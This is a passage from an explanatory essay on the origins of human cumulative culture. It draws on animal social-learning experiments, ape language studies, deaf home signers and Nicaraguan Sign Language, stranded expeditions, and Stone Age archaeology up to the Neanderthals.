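
All five bees that learned had partners that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately all failed to learn. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee following close behind a squeezing partner ends up squeezing through too, so it can repeat the right movements without imitating them in the usual sense.

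These experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't work out alone. But they don't show accumulation, because people invented both skills and no bee or chimpanzee improved them. These animals may struggle as much to make difficult discoveries as to pass them on, as in Kulveit's story of the 128-bit spell.

### Patterns and routes that improve as animals pass them on

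*Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (Claidière, Smith and colleagues, 2014) did find improvement in baboons. For less than half a second, a touchscreen showed a grid of 16 squares, four of them red. The baboon then had to touch the places where the red squares had been, and got some wheat if at least three were right. The next baboon saw the pattern the first had touched, including any mistakes. The team ran six chains of 12 baboons, with 50 patterns in each chain.

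The patterns became more orderly. Only 6.2 percent of the possible patterns have all four squares joined up, as in a line or an L. The odds of such a shape rose by about 21 percent at each handover, or roughly eightfold over the chain, and the odds of success rose about fivefold. The baboons' scores on random patterns fell slightly, so they had not become better at the task. Their mistakes tended to turn scattered squares into shapes that were easier to remember. Different chains ended up with different shapes.

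The experiment shows that passing something through many memories can give it structure that nobody designed. It doesn't show that baboons could do this in the wild, because the computer did all the copying and the baboons could not see one another's screens. When people pass on an invented language, random pairings of words and pictures also turn into a system with rules, which later learners find easier. Some of the order in real languages may have arisen this way, without a special inborn ability, although nothing in the baboons' patterns resembles the nesting that Chomsky wants to explain.

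Homing pigeons come closer to accumulating something useful by themselves. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro repeatedly released pairs of pigeons from the same place and regularly replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer. These pairs found increasingly efficient routes home and did better than pairs that stayed together (Derex 2022, *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*). The newcomers seem to have introduced changes, and the pairs kept those that shortened the route. The experimenters supplied only the turnover, which happens naturally in any flock as birds die and young ones join. But no route can be shorter than a straight line, and one pigeon might have found an equally good route alone.

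Wild primates may also improve on what they copy. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream. Within ten years, macaques were dipping them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste. The primatologist Christophe Boesch thinks that chimpanzees developed their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey in steps, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* cautions that researchers have inferred this history from differences between communities rather than observing it.

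### Cultures that keep going

Because of examples like these, Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that human culture differs because it can keep accumulating changes indefinitely, while other animals' cultures can accumulate changes but eventually stop. They compared culture with other non-genetic ways animals pass things on. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives, but the ants still farm only fungus.

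Morgan suggests that the limit comes from how animals think. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), he gives the example of making his sons' breakfast, which involves fetching the pots, combining the ingredients, cooking them and serving the food. Each goal has its own steps. Animals that cannot imagine long sequences or goals within goals could only develop fairly simple techniques. This makes the cultural explanation similar to theories that humans gained one new ability, particularly Suddendorf's nested scenarios and Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind's sequence memory.

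A culture that has stopped changing is hard to tell from one that is changing slowly. Anyone observing our ancestors during the nearly two million years when their stone tools barely changed would have concluded that their culture was closed. The term "open-ended" describes human culture since then well, but we still need to know what made it possible.

Derex offers a more specific account, based on the difference between refining a technique and exploiting a new natural phenomenon. Chimpanzees make spears by biting the ends of branches into points. With practice and good copying they might make sharper ones, but biting leaves the wood crushed and damp, which limits how sharp the point can get. To get past that limit, they would have to exploit a different phenomenon, such as the cutting power of a stone flake. They could then refine the new method until it too reached a limit, which hardening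 the tip in a fire might overcome.

The bicycle developed in the same way. Riders pushed the earliest ones along with their feet. Later bicycles used leverage through pedals on the front wheel, and manufacturers then built bigger and bigger front wheels to cover more ground with each turn. The bigger wheels made the bicycles dangerously unstable, so manufacturers could not add much more speed until the chain drive let bicycles go faster without a bigger wheel.

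Each new phenomenon people learn to use can also help them discover others. People who kept fires going would have been more likely to notice that heat hardens wood and makes some foods easier to digest. Some phenomena are useless until people have something to combine them with. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but could do almost nothing with electricity.

By this standard, most laboratory experiments on people are no more open-ended than the one with pigeons. For example, participants who pass on designs for paper aeroplanes can only try shapes that can be made from one sheet of paper. These experiments show how people refine things, which some other animals also do, but they hardly test what Derex considers most distinctive about humans.

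Open-ended growth may also need more than the right kind of mind. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, simulated societies in which one string of 0s and 1s stands for a culture and another for the problems it faces. The culture's effectiveness is

*E* = 1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the smallest number of single-digit changes, insertions or deletions that would make the two strings identical, and *L* is the length of the longer string. A culture of 1000 facing the problem 1010 needs one change, so its effectiveness is 0.75. Longer matching strings bring in more resources, but a complex culture costs more to maintain, and a society needs resources to change at all.

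Most of the simulated societies ran out of resources and stagnated. Growth continued only when the culture and its problems evolved together, so that people kept taking on new problems and became good at solving them. The result depends on the assumption that harder problems yield more resources, but it suggests how a species capable of open-ended culture might go a very long time without developing it.

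### Whether anyone has to understand

Pinker thinks technology improves because people reason about how things work, while Boyd and Henrich think it can improve without anyone understanding it. Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi (2019) tested these views with a wheel that rolled down a track. Participants tried to make the wheel go as fast as possible by sliding the weight on each of its four spokes towards or away from the hub.

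Two effects determine the wheel's speed. A weight's resistance to being spun is proportional to *mr*², where *m* is its mass and *r* its distance from the hub, so sliding it halfway to the hub cuts its resistance to a quarter. But an unbalanced wheel starts faster because its heavier side pulls it round, and a weight pulls harder when it is further out. The fastest design is a compromise between the two effects.

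Each participant saw designs and speeds from the previous person in the chain, and the wheels became faster. The researchers also asked participants to predict which of two wheels would win. People late in the chains did no better than people at the start. In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. This did not speed up progress, because most theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who received them explored a narrower range of designs.

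People can improve a design without understanding how it works. Boyd and colleagues argue that half of all small changes to a design help. If so, someone who tries five at random has a 31 in 32 chance of finding at least one that helps, and needs only a stopwatch to recognise it.

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud (2020) disagree, arguing that technology can't accumulate without *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another. People learn much of what they need for this by handling things, and often can't put it into words. A participant might therefore sense where a weight should go but still do badly on a test of explicit understanding. Osiurak and Reynaud also think that people who watch a toolmaker use technical reasoning to work out what each movement achieves, rather than copying blindly.

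In 2021 Osiurak, Reynaud and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment and found that understanding increased as the wheels improved. This contradicts the original finding but doesn't show which caused which, since people who inherit better wheels also have better examples to learn from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

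The wheel experiment also left out the steps where understanding probably matters most. The researchers supplied the wheel, movable weights and an exact measurement of speed, so participants only had to refine a design. Derex accepts that people sometimes discover a new natural phenomenon by luck, but thinks that combining several phenomena into a working device usually takes time and effort before it brings any benefit. A hunting bow is useless until the stave, string and arrow all work together, so a series of small, blind improvements is unlikely to produce the first one.

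The kayak keel of West Greenland seems to have needed both insight and copying errors, since someone had to see that a ship's rudder might help a kayak before other hunters could improve the keel through mistakes in copying it.

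## Apes raised by people, and people cut off from their culture

No ethical experiment could fully swap the upbringings of humans and apes. The closest evidence comes from a few apes that lived in human homes or laboratories, deaf people who grew up without a language, and explorers stranded where their own knowledge was of little use. Most of these cases involve only a handful of individuals, and culture is never the only thing that differs. A home-raised ape, for instance, gets years of individual attention that an ape in a zoo does not.

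### A chimpanzee in the nursery

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a young chimpanzee called Gua. For nine months they treated her just as they treated their baby son Donald, who was about two and a half months older.

*The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg, 1933) describes a test in which each infant had to use a hoe to pull a piece of apple from behind a screen. If the apple lay between the blade and the infant, pulling was enough. If it lay to one side, the infant first had to move the blade behind it. After 200 attempts each, Gua had managed this nine times and Donald seven. An experimenter then began guiding their hands on every fifth attempt. Gua succeeded four times in five from attempt 265, and Donald from attempt 337.

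Gua also seemed to remember for longer than Donald, though the evidence is weak. In the test, a companion left the room through one of two doors, and after a delay the infant had to head for the same door. Donald chose correctly nine times in ten after five minutes, and Gua seven times in ten after half an hour. Random guessing would do at least as well as Gua about one time in six. The infants also had different motives, since Gua was looking for her favourite person and Donald was looking for Gua.

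Donald was clearly the better imitator, and even copied Gua's bark for food. At first Gua responded to more spoken commands, but after nine months Donald understood 107 words and phrases and Gua 95, according to Isegoria's *Ape and Child* (2006). Gua's early lead is not surprising, because chimpanzees mature faster than humans. The experiment ended at about the age when children's vocabularies begin to grow quickly, so it hardly tests how much an ape can learn.

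### Signs and sentences

Gua never learned to speak. Viki, a chimpanzee that another couple raised for six years, managed only a few words. Allen and Beatrix Gardner therefore began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe, in 1966. She learned about 130 signs in about four years, according to *Animal & Human Language*. Schoenemann (2022) notes in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* that she also used them correctly when the person reading her signs could not see what she was naming.

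It is less clear that Washoe made sentences. When she saw a swan, she signed *water* and then *bird*, and many people thought she had invented a name for it. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) pointed out that she might simply have named the water and then the bird.

Terrace and colleagues raised a chimpanzee, Nim, who learned 125 signs. They recorded the order of signs in more than 19,000 of his combinations. Nim had some habits of order, such as putting *more* before another sign 974 times and after one only 124 times. But his utterances did not get longer between the ages of 26 and 45 months, whereas children's grow longer as they find more to say. His longest utterance began "give orange me give eat orange me" and went on in the same way. Videotapes showed that most of his signing followed prompts from his teachers, who had often just signed something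 similar. Nim had dozens of teachers, so a steadier upbringing might have produced better results.

The bonobo Kanzi learned to use symbols without any lessons. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team was trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. She made little progress, but Kanzi, who had been playing nearby, began to use them. He eventually mastered almost 400, according to Linguistic Discovery's *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?*. McDonald, Sevcik and colleagues reported that Kanzi and another young bonobo learned by watching people, while chimpanzees had needed training. Upbringing rather than species may explain the difference, because a chimpanzee that the team later raised from infancy alongside a bonobo also picked up symbols without training.

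Kanzi also came to understand spoken English. Savage-Rumbaugh's team gave him 660 requests, many of them deliberately odd, such as "put the pine needles in the refrigerator". For 416 of these, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror, and in most of those trials the other people in the room wore headphones playing loud music so they could not give him hints. According to Linguistic Discovery, Kanzi responded correctly to 74 percent of requests and a two-year-old girl, Alia, to 65 percent. He could also recognise distorted and computer-generated words, according to *Degraded and computer-generated speech processing in a bonobo*, so he did not depend on a familiar voice.

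Someone who knows the words in a request can often guess its meaning without any grammar. The best test of whether Kanzi, a bonobo, used word order is therefore a set of 20 pairs such as "pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "pour the lemonade in the Coke". If he had ignored word order and guessed, he would have got both sentences right in about five pairs. Schoenemann counts 14, and guessing would do that well only about once in 34,000 tries. The original scorers had marked one response only partly correct in three of those 14 pairs, but guessing would get even 11 or more pairs right only about once in 250 tries.

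The psychologist Clive Wynne thought the scoring of Kanzi's responses was far too generous. When someone asked Kanzi to pour the juice in the egg, he sniffed and shook the bowl, and poured only after the request was repeated several times. But his hesitation doesn't necessarily mean he misunderstood, and in the 40 sentences he did the reverse of what he heard only twice.

Kanzi did much worse when a request joined two things with *and*. Asked to give Rose the water and the doggie, he gave her only the toy dog. He got 22 percent of such requests right. He could clearly keep two nouns in mind, because he could follow requests like "put the ball on the rock", which also has two. Truswell concludes in *Order but no Structure in Bonobo English* that Kanzi followed the order of words but could not group them. A listener has to group "the water and the doggie" into a unit and then fit that unit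 into the rest of the sentence. Small children eventually learn to do this, though slowly.

Truswell's conclusion is close to what Chomsky's theory predicts, but Truswell thinks the simplest form of merge, which adds one word at a time to a growing set, could account for what Kanzi did understand. On this view, Kanzi couldn't build two phrases separately and then join them. However, only a few of the 660 requests required this, and an ape that has handed over one item may think it has done enough.

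### What a human upbringing changes

Living with people seems to change how apes copy. In 1993 Michael Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger showed new actions with objects to three apes raised by people, three captive apes raised by their mothers, and 16 small children. The mother-raised apes seldom copied both the person's result and method. The human-raised apes copied both about as often as the children did, and did better than the children after a two-day delay.

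The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people also acquire the ability to imitate through their upbringing. If so, the accurate copying that human culture depends on is partly a product of that culture. Evidence from three apes can't settle whether she is right, but it shows that an ape brain can support more imitation than apes usually develop. This makes it harder to explain most apes' limited copying by the limits of their brains.

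New abilities can be hard to distinguish from a new willingness to cooperate. Kanzi and another bonobo, Panbanisha, learned to make stone tools, according to Savage-Rumbaugh (2005). P-Suke, a bonobo less used to people, still refused even to hold a rock in each hand after more than 100 lessons, so we can't tell what P-Suke could have learned.

*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) describes the latest tests of Kanzi, who died in March 2025. To test his imagination, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one cup back into the jug. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup 68 percent of the time, though he was never rewarded for it. He was right 69 percent of the time with an imaginary grape. When offered a choice between real and pretend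 juice, he took the real juice in 78 percent of trials, so he probably did not just think the pretend juice was real. The scores are from Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*.

Daniel Povinelli, who also doubted that apes plan, offers a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*. He suggests that the bonobo Kanzi may have noticed which cup the experimenter had left alone. Even if Kanzi did imagine the juice, he was following a game that people had started, whereas two-year-olds invent such games all the time. Kanzi had also spent four decades among people, so we can't assume that other bonobos could do the same.

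Experiments in which people raise apes are unlikely to continue. Wayman reports in *A ‘talking’ ape’s death signals the end of an era* that researchers now mostly study how apes communicate in the wild, and that some question whether people had the right to raise apes between the human and ape worlds.

### Languages that deaf children made

Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign may grow up with no language they can perceive. They still communicate, using their own gestures, called *home sign*. According to *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts*, they start from the gestures of the hearing people around them. But they also add order that those people do not supply. Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander (1998) compared deaf children in the United States and Taiwan and found that the two groups' gesture sentences were more like each other than like those of their own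 mothers. For example, both groups tended to put the thing acted on before the action.

The limits of home sign became clearer in Nicaragua, where a school in Managua began to bring deaf children together in the late 1970s. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, but the children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the bus. Younger children learned the resulting signs from older ones, and these signs developed into Nicaraguan Sign Language.

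Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked signers who had entered the community at different times to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. When hearing Nicaraguans gestured while speaking, they showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and the first cohort of signers mostly did the same. Later cohorts usually made one sign for *roll* and another for *down*, as most spoken languages do. Separate signs resemble the event less, but people can recombine them to describe a cat that rolls up or a ball that bounces down. Home signers seldom use separate signs in this way. Turkish home signers used a single combined gesture for about half of such events and showed only the direction in about a third, according to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*.

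The cohorts had the same kind of brain, so genes cannot explain the difference between them. The children turned irregular signing into a system that no adult could have taught them, which suggests a strong inborn readiness for language. But one isolated child did not get nearly as far as a community with new learners arriving every year. Passing the language on may have helped give it order, as with the baboons' patterns. The community was also growing, and later cohorts met other signers at a younger age, so we can't say how much each factor contributed.

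The new language also seems to have affected how its users thought about other people. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave signers a picture test about a person who does not know that an object has moved. Adults from the first cohort, who had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than younger signers. They improved over the next two years, after learning more of these signs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reached a similar conclusion about adult home signers, who are sociable and have watched people interact all their lives. The two-year-olds who outdid apes on social tests may therefore owe some of their later lead to the words they were learning.

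### Exact numbers without number words

The best-controlled evidence concerns number. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four Nicaraguan home signers in their twenties. All four had jobs, handled money and could tell, for instance, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. For comparison, the researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

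The home signers held up fingers to show how many things they had seen. For up to three items, they were always right. Above three, even with unlimited time, they were exactly right only 44 percent of the time, although usually close. One held up nine fingers when describing a story about ten sheep. When asked to match a number of counters or knocks without naming the number, they were right on 33 percent of trials above three. The hearing and deaf comparison groups, who counted, scored 91 and 94 percent.

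The home signers did understand that a collection has an exact number. In another test, the experimenter put objects in a box, showed their number with fingers, and then stirred the objects, removed one or made some other change. The home signers repeated the original gesture 97 percent of the time when the number had stayed the same, and never when it had changed. But they seem to have lacked a reliable way to find the new number. They sometimes matched their fingers to objects they could see, but none used fingers to keep track of knocks, where this would have helped most.

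Four people is a small sample, and a person without language has missed more than number words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* found that deaf children who learn their first language late have trouble even with small quantities, so a more general effect of the lack of language may be involved. But number words also seem to matter. Researchers gave a matching task to 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who all have a language but differ in how high they can count. None matched numbers exactly beyond those they had words for.

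The home signers could earn and spend money, and presumably save it, but to plan how to make a harvest last, they would have had to judge the amounts by eye.

Children who have suffered extreme neglect are a much poorer guide to how people fare without their culture. Genie, a Californian girl, had spent most of her life alone in one room when the authorities found her in 1970, aged 13. She later learned many words but little grammar. But she had also been hungry, beaten and deprived of affection, so isolation may not be the only cause.

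### The lost expeditions

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich treat cases of stranded explorers as repeated natural experiments. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships and a three-year supply of food to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that the crews eventually set out on foot and that all 129 members of the expedition died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for centuries, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat".

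Boyd and colleagues describe how the Netsilik hunted seals for that fat. A hunter looked for a seal's breathing hole under snow, which muffled footsteps. The hunter opened the hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt its shape with a curved piece of antler. After covering most of the hole again, the hunter hung a bit of down over the gap and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The harpoon needed a head that came off in the seal and a strong line to hold the animal. Boyd and colleagues argue that the sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work out these methods, but failed.

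The comparison is imperfect. Some 105 men left the ships together, while the Inuit lived in small groups because the region, which Boyd and colleagues call unproductive even by Arctic standards, could not feed large ones. The men were already ill, perhaps partly from lead in their tinned food, and had little reason to practise sealing while the tins lasted. Boyd and colleagues contrast them with Roald Amundsen, who survived two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik to hunt seals, make skin clothing and drive dogs. But Amundsen's party had seven men and plenty of food.

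The Burke and Wills expedition is better evidence about learning. According to Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Robert Burke, William Wills and two companions left Cooper's Creek, in central Australia, for the north coast in 1860 with five camels, a horse and food for 12 weeks. On the way back they ran short of food and began to eat the animals, and one of the men, Charles Gray, died. When the other three reached Cooper's Creek, the party waiting for them had left that same morning.

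The local Yandruwandha people gave the explorers fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo, but apparently not to prepare it as the Yandruwandha did. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which may be why Burke and Wills wasted away while eating large amounts of it. The last man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Bad luck and bad leadership put the men in danger, but they also failed to work out how to live there, despite having months to do so.

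None of this refutes Pinker's claim that ideas are "fine-tuned by feedback in the lifetime of individuals", since two desperate years may be too short for that. Some groups did improvise successfully. In 1743 four Russian hunters were stranded on an island in Svalbard with one musket and enough powder for 12 shots. When the powder ran out, they made spearheads from iron they found in driftwood, killed a polar bear and used its tendons to string a bow. Their first clay lamp leaked, so they sealed the next one with flour paste. Three were still alive when a ship arrived six years later.

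The men's reasoning was impressive, and a list of famous disasters omits cases like theirs. But they came from Russia's Arctic coast and already knew about bows, lamps, reindeer and scurvy, so they had to replace missing equipment, which is much easier than inventing a way of life.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a fairer test, because they were healthy adults in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors lost the kayak, the bow, the three-pronged fishing spear and the long entrance tunnels that kept snow houses warm. They remembered that kayaks and bows had existed, but for about 40 years nobody could recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with these tools in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population stopped falling and began to grow. As in Tasmania, the community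 was small, so few people could work on the problem. Still, the only apparent obstacle was that they didn't know how to make the tools.

### Signs that faded and signs that grew

Washoe later took part in a rough equivalent of the Nicaraguan school. Researchers placed Loulis, a ten-month-old chimpanzee, with Washoe and three other signing chimpanzees to see whether signs would pass from ape to ape. They reported that Loulis used 51 signs in just over five years. But when Esteban Rivas later analysed the group's signing, Loulis was using four signs, while the chimpanzees that people had trained were still using between 38 and 55. Two of Loulis's signs resembled gestures that all chimpanzees make. The third was pointing with the whole hand, which untrained captive chimpanzees also do. The fourth was *chase*, which people had by then been signing to Loulis for years.

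The comparison is uneven because Loulis was only one animal with four companions, whereas the Nicaraguan children had a whole school. But the children had no fluent signer to learn from, while Washoe had had devoted human teachers. Human culture gave apes abilities they would not otherwise have shown, and a human brain was enough to begin a language but not to count ten objects, so neither the culture nor the brain is sufficient alone. The apes lost most of what people had taught them the first time they passed it on, whereas each new group of children made the language richer.

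## The archaeological record and the spread into new environments

The main explanations predict different orders of events, so dates can help distinguish them. If raw intelligence drove human success, tools should have improved as brains grew. If a single new ability was the cause, a burst of invention should have followed soon after that ability evolved. If culture was, technology could have kept improving long after brains stopped growing.

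The table compares fossil brain sizes with the first good evidence of other changes among hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. The brain volumes are rough typical figures. Most of the Stone Age dates come from two reviews, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) and *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025).

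| Years ago | Brain volume (cm³) | First good evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | 450 | Flaked stone tools | One statistical estimate is 3.9 million |
| 1.75 million | 600–900 | Hand-axes | The estimated origin is 1.82 million |
| 780,000 | 900–1,200 | Controlled fire | Possible traces go back 1.5 million years |
| 500,000–400,000 | 1,100–1,300 | Stone tools with handles, wooden spears | Wood rarely survives, so these may be much older |
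| 300,000 | 1,300–1,450 | Early *Homo sapiens* | Few fossils of this age exist |
| 140,000–75,000 | 1,300–1,500 | Ornaments, engraved patterns | Pigments go back 500,000 years but may have had practical uses |
| 45,000 | 1,300–1,500 | Pictures of animals, needles with eyes | One Indonesian painting may be 51,000 years old |
| 12,000–10,000 | 1,350 | Farming | It began separately in several regions, at different times |
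| 5,500–5,000 | 1,350 | Writing | People had made tally marks for tens of thousands of years |

Most of these things probably began earlier, because archaeologists are unlikely to have found the first example of anything.

The oldest stone tools predate large brains, and their makers' brains were hardly bigger than a chimpanzee's. At Nyayanga in Kenya, archaeologists found 2.9-million-year-old tools alongside teeth of *Paranthropus*, a side branch of the human family with heavy jaws and a small brain. Brains then doubled in size by a million years ago and almost doubled again by 200,000 years ago, according to Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution*. Technology did not keep pace, since hominins went on making hand-axes for more than a million years. Ornaments, pictures, farming and writing all appeared after brains had reached roughly their present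 size.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of cumulative culture by measuring how complicated toolmaking was at different times (*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*). They broke each method into "procedural units", or separate steps, such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking it. They analysed 62 methods from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back*.

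The researchers also needed to know how complex a tool could get without techniques passed down from earlier generations. They looked at tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked at random in experiments, and tools made by people with no experience of stoneworking. These took between one and six steps to make, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

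Until 1.8 million years ago, hominins' methods took two to four steps, well within that range. The methods took four to seven steps over the next 1.2 million years, and between five and 18 after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins had come to rely on cumulative culture by then. This reliance may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

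The date is best read as the latest likely one, because people can inherit a technique even if it is simple enough for them to invent. The six-step limit is uncertain too. The beginners were modern people who had seen knives all their lives, which probably helped them, but they had far less time to practise than a hominin who made tools to survive. The longest method in a sample tends to be longer when the sample is bigger, so the jump may look larger than it was if more of the 62 methods came from recent periods.

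Other evidence supports a date in the Middle Pleistocene, the period from about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points to experiments in which modern people found it very hard to learn to make the stone tools of this period alone or just by watching. Fixing a stone to a handle was also difficult, because it required an adhesive as well as the two parts. At Jaljulia in Israel, toolmakers struck carefully planned flakes from finished hand-axes. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* also interprets this combination of techniques as cumulative culture.

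Knowledge of toolmaking seems to have survived for a very long time before it began to build up. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in time between dated African sites with the simple flake tools known as Oldowan. They found none long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make them. This could mean that each generation reliably taught the next, or that the tools were so simple that hominins kept reinventing them.

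### What a count of steps leaves out

A tool can be easy to make but hard to use. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, give the example of the wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany. Each is a single sharpened piece of wood, but hunting with one takes a great deal of skill and knowledge of the prey. They also compare antler and stone spear points, which have the same number of parts. Antler is probably easier to work, though, because a toolmaker can scrape it into shape gradually, while one bad blow can ruin a stone.

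How steps fit together may matter more than how many there are. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* compares how toolmakers removed a flake in the Oldowan and in the late Acheulean, the last period of hand-axes. The later method added only one main step, preparing the edge, but that step contained smaller steps, which raised the number of levels of nested goals from four to six. A simple count of steps would largely miss this nesting, which Suddendorf and Chomsky, in different ways, consider distinctively human.

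Much of what people know leaves no trace, because string, nets, bags and digging sticks rot, and stories and marriage rules leave no physical remains. Colagè and d'Errico cite research finding that present-day African foragers, whose minds are as modern as anyone's, may leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. The absence of ornaments at an ancient site is therefore weak evidence that its inhabitants could not think symbolically. Speech may likewise be much older than the oldest objects that seem to require it.

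### How people must have taught each other

Colagè and d'Errico looked beyond stone tools to 103 techniques and customs, including glue, poison, burial and fishing. For each one, they asked how much observation or teaching a learner would need, at minimum, to acquire it. Watching from a distance might be enough to learn to use a stone as a hammer, while other skills might require an expert to slow down, guide the learner's hands or explain. They scored each one using archaeology, experiments and studies of living societies, then changed about 12 percent of the scores after consulting specialists.

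Colagè and d'Errico found that deliberate demonstration was the main method of teaching skills from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago. Demonstration combined with explanation then became more important, and was the main method by 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. After about 75,000 years ago, learners often had to master separate skills that they could combine in different ways. Colagè and d'Errico think some form of explanation, perhaps with gestures as well as speech, existed by 600,000 years ago, and that modern language emerged gradually between 200,000 and 75,000 years ago.

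The dates in their list also show how much the pace increased. Hominins had acquired 18 of the 103 items by 600,000 years ago, or about one every 150,000 years. They added 33 more by 100,000 years ago, or about one every 15,000 years, and the other 52 since then, or about one every 1,800 years. The exact rates depend on what the researchers chose to list, which includes 11 kinds of art. But we would expect the pace to increase if new techniques were built from existing ones, as in Lewis and Laland's simulations.

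Like the stone tools, Colagè and d'Errico's reconstruction suggests that the Middle Pleistocene was important, but it is not fully independent evidence. Complicated techniques receive scores for complicated teaching, so if techniques became more complicated over time, teaching will appear to have done so too. Colagè and d'Errico tested whether poor preservation could explain the order in which the items appear and found almost no correlation. That is reassuring about the items on the list, but the test can't include customs that left nothing behind.

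### A late mutation or a long, patchy change

The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago changed the human brain and made fully modern language and symbolic thought possible. By then, people with modern skeletons had lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years, but in Klein's view they had behaved much like Neanderthals. Soon afterwards they were carving figures, making elaborate bone tools and settling Eurasia and Australia. The argument is appealing because it is hard to see why people who could invent such useful things would have waited so long.

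Scientific American also describes the change as sudden and late, but suggests that the trigger was cultural, quite possibly the invention of language by people whose brains were already capable of it. It dates the first clearly symbolic objects, two engraved pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa, to about 77,000 years ago.

In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the supposed signs of modern behaviour had appeared in Africa one by one, over a much longer period, rather than in a revolution. Later finds have mostly supported them. Colagè and d'Errico list ornaments from 140,000 years ago, formal burials from 120,000 and engravings from 110,000, all far too early for Klein's mutation to explain.

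The new behaviour also appeared and disappeared in different places. Toolmakers in southern Africa made finely shaped stone points, known as Still Bay points, between about 77,000 and 70,000 years ago and then stopped. The loss of skills in small, scattered populations might explain why people gave up a technique, but a brain mutation would not. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* notes that the best early evidence of symbolic behaviour is from the southern coast, but that the first great population expansion began in eastern Africa. It proposes that migrants carried the new customs north soon after 70,000 years ago, and finds traces of such a migration in DNA inherited from mothers.

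Genetics raises another problem for Klein's hypothesis. The ancestors of the San of southern Africa began to separate from those of other living people well over 100,000 years ago, yet the San and everyone else have the same capacity for language. If a mutation 50,000 years ago produced that capacity, it must have later spread through every human population. Interbreeding could have spread it, but a simpler explanation is that the capacity existed before the populations began to separate.

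The increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago seems to be real. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study that found the decay of older objects did not explain it. But a rapid increase in the number of objects doesn't require a change in the brain, any more than the spread of printing in Europe did.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a good test of these views because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500,000 years ago and they evolved brains as large as ours. According to Scientific American, larger brains evolved independently in at least three lineages: our own in Africa, Neanderthals in Europe and late *Homo erectus* in eastern Asia. Neanderthals also had *ARHGAP11B*, the gene that enlarges the cortex in laboratory animals. If brain size were enough, they should have achieved about as much as we have.

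Neanderthals controlled fire, hunted large animals, buried some of their dead and glued stone points to handles with tar that they made by heating birch bark. Their methods of working stone changed over time and were as complicated as those of people in Africa at the time. Some researchers date painted marks in Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, before modern humans are known to have lived there, although others dispute the dates. If Neanderthals made the marks, symbolic behaviour can't have depended on a mutation that arose later in our own lineage.

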